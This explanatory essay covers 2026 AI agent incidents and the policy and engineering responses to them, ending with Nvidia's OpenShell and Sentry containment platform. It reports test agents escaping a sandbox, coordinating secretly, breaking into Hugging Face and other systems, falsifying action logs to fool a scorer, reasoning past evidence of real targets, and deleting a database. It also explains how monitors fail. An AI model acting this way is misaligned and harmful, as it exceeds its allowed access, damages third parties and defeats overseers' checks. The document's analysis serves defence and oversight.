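# AI agent safety failures: industry security products, a slowdown, or regulation

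## The agent incidents of 2026 and the three responses

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had reached the open internet and broken into another company's computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then found similar cases in its own records, and more cases were reported through September. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations. AI companies, their critics and governments have since argued over what to do about these failures.

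An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which acts over many steps with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that answers questions about a gym's timetable, an agent can log in and book the class. *First autonomous agentic attack documented in Australia* (CybersecAsia, 2026) describes a Melbourne man, employed by a firm that develops AI products, who was experimenting with an agent program called OpenClaw and asked it to book him into a popular early-morning class. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of an agent doing what the user asked in a way the user never approved.

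There are two broad ways to prevent this. Containment limits what an agent can reach or do, whatever it tries. If the gym's software had refused such changes from a customer's account, the agent's method would have done no harm. Alignment means making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. An aligned assistant would have told the man that the class was full.

Companies that test agents contain them mainly with a sandbox, a computing environment built to keep what runs inside it from reaching anything outside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed the first incidents, Anthropic made a hardened sandbox without internet access the default for all its cybersecurity tests. By default, this sandbox can connect only to the model itself.

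### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented incident began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release it.

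OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards on its public products because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the missing safeguards as the standing instructions that public versions receive, the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working text it generates before acting, but did not run them on these tests. Only the sandbox remained to contain the agents, and they got out of it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software.

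OpenAI later estimated that its public product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in this kind of test. It also estimated that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The second estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is based on the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying the incident.

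The best source for the number of agents is an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. These 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

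The Indian Express (2026) published a much larger number, quoting Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that Hugging Face had reported "over 17,000 agents" attacking it for "days and weeks". This misstates Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported "more than 17,000 recorded events". An event is a single action in a log, and one agent can perform many. The company's later reconstruction, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The figure to use is 700 agents over about four and a half days.

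Press accounts also differ on dates. The intrusion into Hugging Face came in July, but The Indian Express, drawing on CNBC, placed it in May. In May, during training runs, OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another and first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, but it found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack.

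According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud systems ran in a mode that only simulates the result.

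Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the campaign could not have raised their scores.

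METR's interpretation is stronger on this point because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had only the traces of their actions. But METR's work also has limits. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including one they added at the company's request. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They could not question the main model, and they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

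In the transcripts, many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused outright ("clearly unethical. We won't"). Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer, not the humans in charge.

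### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, using AI tools that sift its security logs. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to an open-weight Chinese model running on its own machines. When the company published its account on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model was responsible for the attack.

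OpenAI did not know either, although it had received warnings over more than seven weeks. The OpenAI technical report describes them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the software service offline. Security staff found signs of a serious compromise and repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another.

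On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already cancelled some in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) made its first public admission on 21 July. Fortune (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

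The alert of 19 July came from a second line of attack, on OpenAI's own research computers rather than on Hugging Face. Agents had gained full administrator control of a cluster there. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products, but the agents had got into the systems of the company that was supposed to be containing them.

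### The other disclosures

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three break-ins that Anthropic's staff found among 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, and reported that a scan of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe.

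All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside supplier. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access. A configuration error had left it connected, so these models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
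- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, recognised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

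In July Anthropic judged the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In its view, the models had received false information and acted on it more or less reasonably. By September the company had changed its mind, and it now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with increasingly strong evidence that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. When they showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

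The company also still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. I see no contradiction, because the models had the opportunity due to weak containment and used it as they did due to weak alignment.

In a later re-creation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

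Less is public about the remaining cases. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) names Meta and Google among the companies that disclosed incidents, and ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's systems had broken into other organisations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, revealed that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as another improvised message board, and that OpenAI had stayed quiet about it for weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and to an Australian government health site. It also cites an Axios report that leading labs were investigating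 tens of thousands of incidents, most of them from testing and experiments.

### Tests and ordinary use

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened under unusual conditions, because the companies had deliberately removed safeguards and instructed the models to hack something. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was a simulation.

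Failures in ordinary use differ from those in tests. The Melbourne agent was not told to attack anything and, as far as has been reported, neither was a Claude-powered coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds earlier in the year. The harm in such cases has been smaller and mostly limited to the user or someone nearby. But any business or individual can use an agent, while the dangerous tests are run by a handful of labs that can change their procedures within weeks. A remedy for one setting may therefore do little for the other.

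### July to December 2026

- 8 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents build their message board and break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI admits that its models were responsible.
- 30 July: Anthropic discloses its first three cases.
- 26 August: OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators publish their reports. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and keeps its largest planned training run on hold.
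- September: Anthropic discloses its fourth case, and the heads of several AI companies call for slower development.
- 28 September: Nvidia launches its Open Agent Safety Platform.
- 16 November: California sues OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.
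- 3 December: The White House announces that six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord from September, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### Three responses

Nvidia and its partners regard the incidents as an engineering problem. They offer a security platform of software and hardware that contains and monitors agents, and Nvidia says it could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, want a deliberate slowdown in the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Legislators and critics of the industry want binding regulation, with legal duties on AI developers that a public body enforces. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported that the first disclosures had already increased pressure for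 regulation in the United States and Europe.

A person can favour all three responses, and the camps overlap in practice. Anthropic is a partner in Nvidia's platform, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a slowdown. OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes and paused some of its training in the same weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he does not oppose regulation outright, though he calls the recent demands for it a distraction. The camps disagree about whether engineering is enough without a slowdown or regulation, and about who should decide whether it is.

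## The case for better engineering and existing law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent defender of the view that AI companies can fix their agents without slowing down or new AI-specific laws. He made the case at length to Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host, in an interview published on 23 September 2026, five days before Nvidia launched its platform. Much of the interview was about the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia had bought Hugging Face that month for $13 billion, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*, so Huang was speaking as head of a company that owned the victim and was the labs' main chip supplier.

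His argument, from that interview and other speeches, has five steps.

1. The incidents were failures of isolation. Huang regards an agent as a piece of software that someone has given an objective and that plans its way there. He finds nothing mysterious in agents working together, since engineers have run many programs side by side for decades, as 冷眸 (2026) relates in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview. OpenAI's first fault was to let software under test reach the outside world. The second was alignment, by which Huang meant telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*.

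2. Isolation is an engineering problem. When a test environment leaks, engineers find the root cause, repair it and change the procedure. Huang described the tools in Washington on 2 December, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C*. Agents should get only the permissions they need, which security engineers call least privilege, and their owners should monitor them continuously. Before release, teams of attackers and defenders should work against each other inside a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real system.

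3. Safety work is itself progress in AI. An unsafe technology is not an advanced one, Huang argued, as quoted by 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. He took a similar line in 2023, in Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*. One of his examples then was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on a defined set of documents. On this view, a general slowdown would also delay the techniques that make AI safer.

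4. A company that doubts its product can hold it back. "These are companies with agency," Huang told Klein, in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. A carmaker that knows its new model is unsafe can decline to sell it, and so can an AI lab.

5. Existing law already punishes harm. Companies that release unsafe products face civil claims and possibly criminal charges. Huang wants the authorities to apply the laws they have.

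If all five claims are true, a slowdown or a new AI law would add little. Better engineering also has the advantage of speed, because a lab can start repairing its sandboxes today, while legislators may need years to agree on a law.

Anthropic's four incidents, which all began with a test environment left online by mistake, support the first step well. OpenAI's case fits Huang's argument less well, because its agents had to break out of a sandbox. Isolation is still an engineering problem there, but engineers have to contain agents that look for flaws, and each new model may be better at finding them than the one before. Huang's account of alignment also seems too simple. Many of OpenAI's agents knew that they were exceeding their task, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation.

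### The comparison with chip design

Huang's most specific proposal comes from his own industry. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most AI labs put about 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to flip, and Dina reports his estimate that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. (Nvidia would sell much of it.)

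Verification means checking, before a factory makes a chip, that the design does what its specification requires. Chip companies spend heavily on it because they cannot easily repair a fault in finished silicon. Huang says AI labs, by contrast, spent more than a decade trying to make AI useful at all, and naturally put most of their people and computers into that. Now that customers depend on the results, he says, the labs have to turn from research organisations into product companies. *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* (Whiteside) reports that he made the same point to CBS News and compared AI with the airline industry, where safety is critical but passengers need not be afraid.

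The 80% figures are rough, because "effort" could mean staff, money or computing time, and the split would differ for each. Still, a lab could publish a ratio and an auditor could check it, which makes it more useful than a general promise to take safety seriously.

Verification can establish less about an agent than about a chip, which weakens the comparison. Chip engineers test a design against a detailed specification of correct behaviour. Nobody has written one for an agent that may receive any request on any computer system. For example, the man in Melbourne who wanted a place in a gym class did not think to forbid changes to the booking system. Some models, unlike chips, can also tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic's newer models did so when the company re-created one of its incidents, so it is unclear what they would do on a real system.

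The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, which is part of the work that Huang wants labs to expand. Ten times as much of this testing would give agents many more chances to escape, unless the labs repaired their containment first. Huang does put containment first, and his digital twins are meant to give agents realistic targets that are not real companies. But a lab that moved its budget from capability to evaluation before fixing containment could make escapes more likely for a while.

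### Which rules Huang accepts

Huang is less hostile to regulation than headlines have made him sound. In mid-September, at software company Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, he said market forces were enough: "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (quoted in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*). A week later he told Klein that he would "absolutely add more regulation" for cars if something was missing, and that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, should write new rules for robotaxis if the current ones fall short.

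The two statements fit together if the first is about AI in general and the second is about a product that contains it. Huang has made this distinction since at least 2023, when he said that AI would reach people as products and services, and that each industry's existing framework would govern them. But he has become more wary of new regulation. In January 2023 he said that AI would create powerful tools requiring legal regulation and social norms that nobody had yet worked out, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says AI will need regulation, social norms* (2023). In an April 2026 talk reported by Stanford (2026), he warned against "premature regulation". In the CBS interview he said that new rules should wait until there is a clear gap in the existing ones, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new law.

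Huang also objects to AI companies asking for relief from existing laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an antitrust waiver so that labs could work together on safety. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that some AI firms, which he did not name, wanted shields from liability. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," Huang told Klein. He has a good point about liability, because a company that calls its technology dangerous and also asks for protection from lawsuits is asking the public to carry the risk. An antitrust waiver is different, though Huang treats the two requests as one. It would let competitors agree on precautions but would not excuse any of them from paying for damage.

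He also concedes more than his reputation suggests. He supports outside safety auditors, whom he compares to the financial industry's independent auditors. At Dreamforce, he said that a company that senses it is losing control of its development should pause, fix the problem and then continue. If labs said they had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have to ...". According to 冷眸, he promised to shut down Nvidia too if it ever lost control.

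Huang accepts withholding, pausing and even closing, all of which would slow AI development. But he rejects the idea that companies need to slow down together, or that a government should tell them when to do so.

Huang's comparisons are awkward for his argument because the industries he chose are subject to mandatory outside checks. US regulators certify airliners before they carry passengers, and the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. People trust these industries partly because outsiders can withhold approval. Huang could reply that these rules cover particular products and activities, and that he has never opposed such rules. But no industry's regulator was responsible for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so only general law applied to them. Much of his disagreement with those who want binding regulation is about whether this kind of gap would justify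 new rules by his own test.

### The White House and other allies

The Trump administration has largely adopted the same position. On 29 September, the day after Nvidia launched its platform, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord makes industry self-regulation the federal government's response to the incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

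The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- technical controls on each model during training and use, including controls to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal

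Most of the accord is close to what Huang told Klein he wanted. It also shares his principle that "every company" is responsible for developing its own technology safely, as the text is quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said it showed the companies accepting responsibility.

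Competition is the reason Trump and Huang give most openly. In July, Huang warned policymakers that "science fiction" fears could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). In November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). The argument has some force, because a rule that binds only American labs does not restrain a Chinese one. But it is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim at Dreamforce that speed versus safety is a false choice (ETV Bharat, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*, 2026). If safety work does not slow development, a law requiring that work should not slow it much either. To hold both views, Huang would have to argue that legislators would require the wrong safety work.

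Two further reasons implicit in the accord's terms would support that reply. The first is that the technology is changing quickly. The signatories put off legislation until it has developed further, and a statute that specified the sandboxes of 2026 might well be useless by 2028. The second is that the companies have specialist knowledge. They are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves, presumably because few people elsewhere know how a frontier model behaves in training.

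Both are better arguments against detailed technical rules than against law in general. A duty to report a break-in within a few days, for example, would not go out of date when the models change. OpenAI had plenty of specialist knowledge and still missed more than seven weeks of warnings.

Another, simpler reason Trump has given is that he doubts the danger. *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (龙, 2026) describes how he phoned in while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and told the audience that the whole thing was a hoax and that AI would not take over the world. Huang afterwards praised him for seeing through it, but Huang's own position is more careful. At the same event, he said that the safety part of Amodei's recent essay deserved to be taken seriously, and he criticized its predictions.

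Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a commercial version of the argument. He expects trust and alignment to become the main things that distinguish agents, so that any lab neglecting them "will fall behind". This explains how market forces might make agents safer, as Huang expects, at least where the customer suffers the damage, since a business that loses its database will change supplier. Huang has to rely on the courts when agents harm anyone else. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong, and the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had not chosen the agent.

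### Klein's objections

Klein asked what follows if the labs do not know how to align their models. Huang replied that they should not ship the product. When Klein pointed out that the system in question had never been released, Huang answered that the lab should find the cause, fix it and improve its process. He regards this as an engineering problem as long as the lab knows what the problem is and only has to solve it, and he reserves closure for labs that say their experiments cannot be contained at all.

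This answer is consistent, but its condition for closing a lab may never be met. After each escape, engineers can usually find a specific cause, such as a wrong setting or a previously unknown software flaw. So each failure will look like a problem that somebody understands and can solve, however many there have been. OpenAI's agents got out in May and again in July, and Huang's rule sets no number of escapes after which "we are fixing it" stops being an acceptable answer. It also leaves open who "we" are when he says that we would have to shut the labs down.

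Much of the rule also depends on release. At the All-In Summit, Huang defended recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, arguing that a company may do it internally if it tests the product before selling it. But the most destructive agents of 2026 came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Huang also told Klein that nothing should touch the outside world until it is ready. That standard does cover experiments, but it depends entirely on containment, which failed in OpenAI's case.

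A deeper problem is that "If in doubt, don't ship" gives no protection against people who are wrongly confident. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert in June but saw no need to stop the test. In late September, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The part of Huang's programme that could help is the outside auditor, who has less reason than the company to be optimistic.

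Klein also challenged Huang on competition, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang disagreed. According to Dina, he said that nobody is forcing the labs to launch untested products, and that the idea that companies need legal exemptions to slow down was new to him.

Huang is right that a chief executive can say no. After the July attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the employees were predicting that companies will not show enough restraint, even if they can, while a rival can take their customers and investors. Huang's reply is mostly that companies ought to show it. On the day of the White House signing,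 OpenAI also presented a range of products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

Klein also raised an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI has a 10% chance of destroying society. Huang called the number irresponsible and unscientific, and recalled Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists, who are still in demand. Nobody can derive such a figure from data, but that does not make the risk small. Huang's argument depends on it being small, because lawsuits and prosecutions work only when there are still victims to compensate and courts to hear the case.

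Huang is stricter with agents than with the companies that build them. At a conference in Berlin on 21 October, he promoted OpenShell, the software part of Nvidia's platform, which controls agents from outside and blocks them if they violate company policy, according to KSAT's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* gives the reasoning behind the platform: "You shouldn't ask the thing being watched to police itself." For the labs, Huang accepts self-policing plus an auditor. Companies, unlike agents, have reputations to lose and can be sued. But the accord he signed provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so an auditor who finds a lab's containment inadequate reports to a committee of that lab's own board.

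## How Nvidia's agent safety platform works

Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform has two main parts. OpenShell is free software that runs each agent in a sandbox and checks the requests the agent sends out. Sentry is a monitor on a separate processor, meant to cut an agent off if it gets past OpenShell. Both apply Huang's principle that a monitored system should not be asked to police itself.

### Rules outside the agent

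AI companies have mostly tried to make agents safe by working on the model. They train it to refuse harmful requests, give it standing instructions and filter its inputs and outputs. They also build precautions into the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent by calling it repeatedly, giving it tools and keeping track of the work. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* classes all of these as behavioural controls. They affect what an agent is likely to do but set no hard limit on what it can do, because they depend on how the model responds.

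Instructions fail in several known ways. A user with a plausible reason can persuade an agent to ignore them. Commands hidden in a document that the agent reads can also override them, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An agent can also come up with its own reasons to ignore its instructions, as many of OpenAI's did in July.

Nvidia's OpenShell enforces an access policy, the written rules on which files, networks, tools and credentials an agent may use. It does this from outside the agent's process. An operating system runs each program as a separate process and can stop one from interfering with another. When the agent requests something from another computer, OpenShell checks which program sent the request, where it is going and, for some kinds of traffic, what it would do there. The model's justification for the request plays no part in the decision, and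 the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer.

This is called out-of-process enforcement, and at the launch Nvidia (2026) compared it to browser tabs. Early websites could infect a visitor's computer. Browser makers solved much of the problem by isolating each page, so users didn't have to trust whoever wrote it. The comparison is fair in principle, but a web page needs very little access to the computer, while an agent is useful because it has files, tools and credentials. Its owner therefore has to deliberately make many more openings in the sandbox.

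This approach is attractive because it need not assume anything about the model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) is the purest example. It treats the AI as a source that might produce any action, and proves that the software around it enforces the policy for every possible output. The guarantee would still hold if a lab swapped in a more capable or less aligned model. However, it covers only the kinds of action that the proof describes, so it excludes any effect that nobody modelled.

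Three design rules follow from Nvidia's approach. The boundary must be in place before the agent starts, because a control is ineffective if the agent can choose not to use it. If the agent creates other agents, each gets its own enclosure with a limit on its permissions. Warning signs, such as a high anomaly score, may only reduce an agent's access.

### OpenShell's four parts

Nvidia released OpenShell in March 2026 and has updated it often since. Ashley (2026) pointed out in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* that existing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run inside it without changes. Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes the software as made up of a sandbox, a supervisor, a gateway and a policy prover.

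The sandbox holds the agent and everything it launches, and the same limits apply to code the agent writes itself. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits, since every program must go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. By default the agent can read the system folders but not alter them, and can write only to its working folder and a temporary one. It cannot access anything else unless the policy lists it. The agent also runs without administrator rights, and the kernel blocks many operations that programs could use to break out. To change the file or process rules, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and build a new one.

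Each sandbox has a supervisor that runs separately from the agent. The sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, so all outgoing requests go to the supervisor, which refuses any destination that the policy does not list. Each listing names an address and the programs that may use it. The first time one of these programs runs, OpenShell records its digital fingerprint, and it later blocks the program if the fingerprint has changed.

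The supervisor also holds the real credentials, and the agent gets only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, the supervisor checks the request, then replaces the placeholder with the real credential before forwarding the request. Because the agent never has the real credential, it can't leak it, and a thief who copied the placeholder couldn't use it elsewhere.

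A company may run thousands of these sandboxes, and the gateway manages them. It creates and removes sandboxes, distributes policies and keeps different teams' workspaces apart. It can also update network rules while an agent is running. Anyone who took over the gateway could rewrite the rules for every agent behind it. As of version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, the gateway will not start unless the operator has set up user authentication, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*.

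### What the policy prover establishes

A policy can contain dozens of permissions that are harmless individually but may together allow something nobody intended. For example, an operator might forbid an agent from changing files on a service's website but allow a program that can change the same files in another way. The policy prover looks for such combinations before a policy takes effect.

Suppose P is the set of all actions that a policy permits, and B is the set of actions that the organisation is willing to allow any agent of this kind. The organisation wants to know whether P lies entirely inside B:

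P ⊆ B

The prover tests this by searching for an exception, an action *a* that is in P but not in B. It translates the policy and the boundary into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. If Z3 finds an exception, the prover reports it as a concrete action that a reviewer can judge. If Z3 establishes that no exception can exist, this proves that the policy stays within the boundary.

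Ordinary testing can't give that assurance because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas the logical method covers every case in the model. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (2026), Alex Watson of Nvidia traces the idea to earlier work at Amazon's cloud business, where engineers used it to prove who could reach customers' stored data and servers.

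The version of the policy prover that a developer added to OpenShell in April checked whether a policy let data leave and whether it let the agent write when the policy's author meant it only to read (zredlined, 2026). To check this, the prover needs descriptions of what each permitted program can do and what each credential unlocks. At the time, these descriptions covered only some programs and credentials, including GitHub credentials. The same developer's *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap* listed Slack, other connected services and reasoning across several sandboxes as future work.

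The last item matters because agents can work together. One agent might be allowed to read private data and another to post on the internet. Each policy could pass its own check, but together the agents could publish the data if they had a way to communicate. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters at the September launch that its tools use mathematical methods to detect agents that get around restrictions by creating sub-agents. So the prover may cover more of these cases than it did in April.

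The prover proves a fact about a policy, but concluding from it that the agent cannot do something requires several other assumptions.

The access policy that sets an agent's boundary has to be the right one. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* separates verification, which shows that a policy does what its author intended, from validation, which checks whether the author intended the right thing. Logic can be used only for verification, and choosing the right policy is often harder.

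The model must also match the real services. If a prover treats a request as a read, the service must only read. Some services change something whenever a program fetches a record, for instance by marking a message as seen. The proof won't cover that side effect unless somebody has described it.

Finally, the enforcing software and the kernel beneath it have to work as written. Nvidia concedes that enforcement is "not infallible". Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, notes that in 2025 security researchers found a critical flaw in another Nvidia product, a toolkit for running AI programs in containers. The flaw let a program escape from its container. I think this is the most serious assumption when the agents are good hackers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in an internal service that they were supposed to use. OpenShell's supervisor is also a service that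 agents are supposed to use, and it handles whatever they send it.

### Sentry

Nvidia built Sentry in case the software fails. Sentry runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that sits between a server and the network. A DPU has its own computing cores and handles jobs that the server's main processor would otherwise do, such as moving data and enforcing network rules. Nvidia's current DPU is BlueField-4.

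The DPU is inside the same server as the agent but works as a separate computer. Nvidia says it keeps monitoring traffic and enforcing rules even if an attacker takes control of the server's own operating system. An agent that broke out of OpenShell and gained administrator access to the server would therefore still have to get past the DPU to reach anything outside it.

The BlueField-4 is well placed to stop an agent. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, a design for a large data-centre system, it is on the server's only path to the AI model. An agent has to call the model each time it decides what to do next, so if Sentry cuts that path, the agent can't plan another step. Programs it had already started might keep running, but a DPU can block their traffic too. In one version of the hardware, BlueField Astra, the DPU controls all network traffic into and out of the machine.

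Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry analyses traffic between agents, models and outside services, and can take into account an agent's identity and permissions. The operator's policy determines what Sentry blocks. Operators can also add specialised AI models that look for unusual behaviour. These models are more flexible than fixed rules, but they can miss things or raise false alarms, which brings back some of the uncertainty that out-of-process enforcement was supposed to remove.

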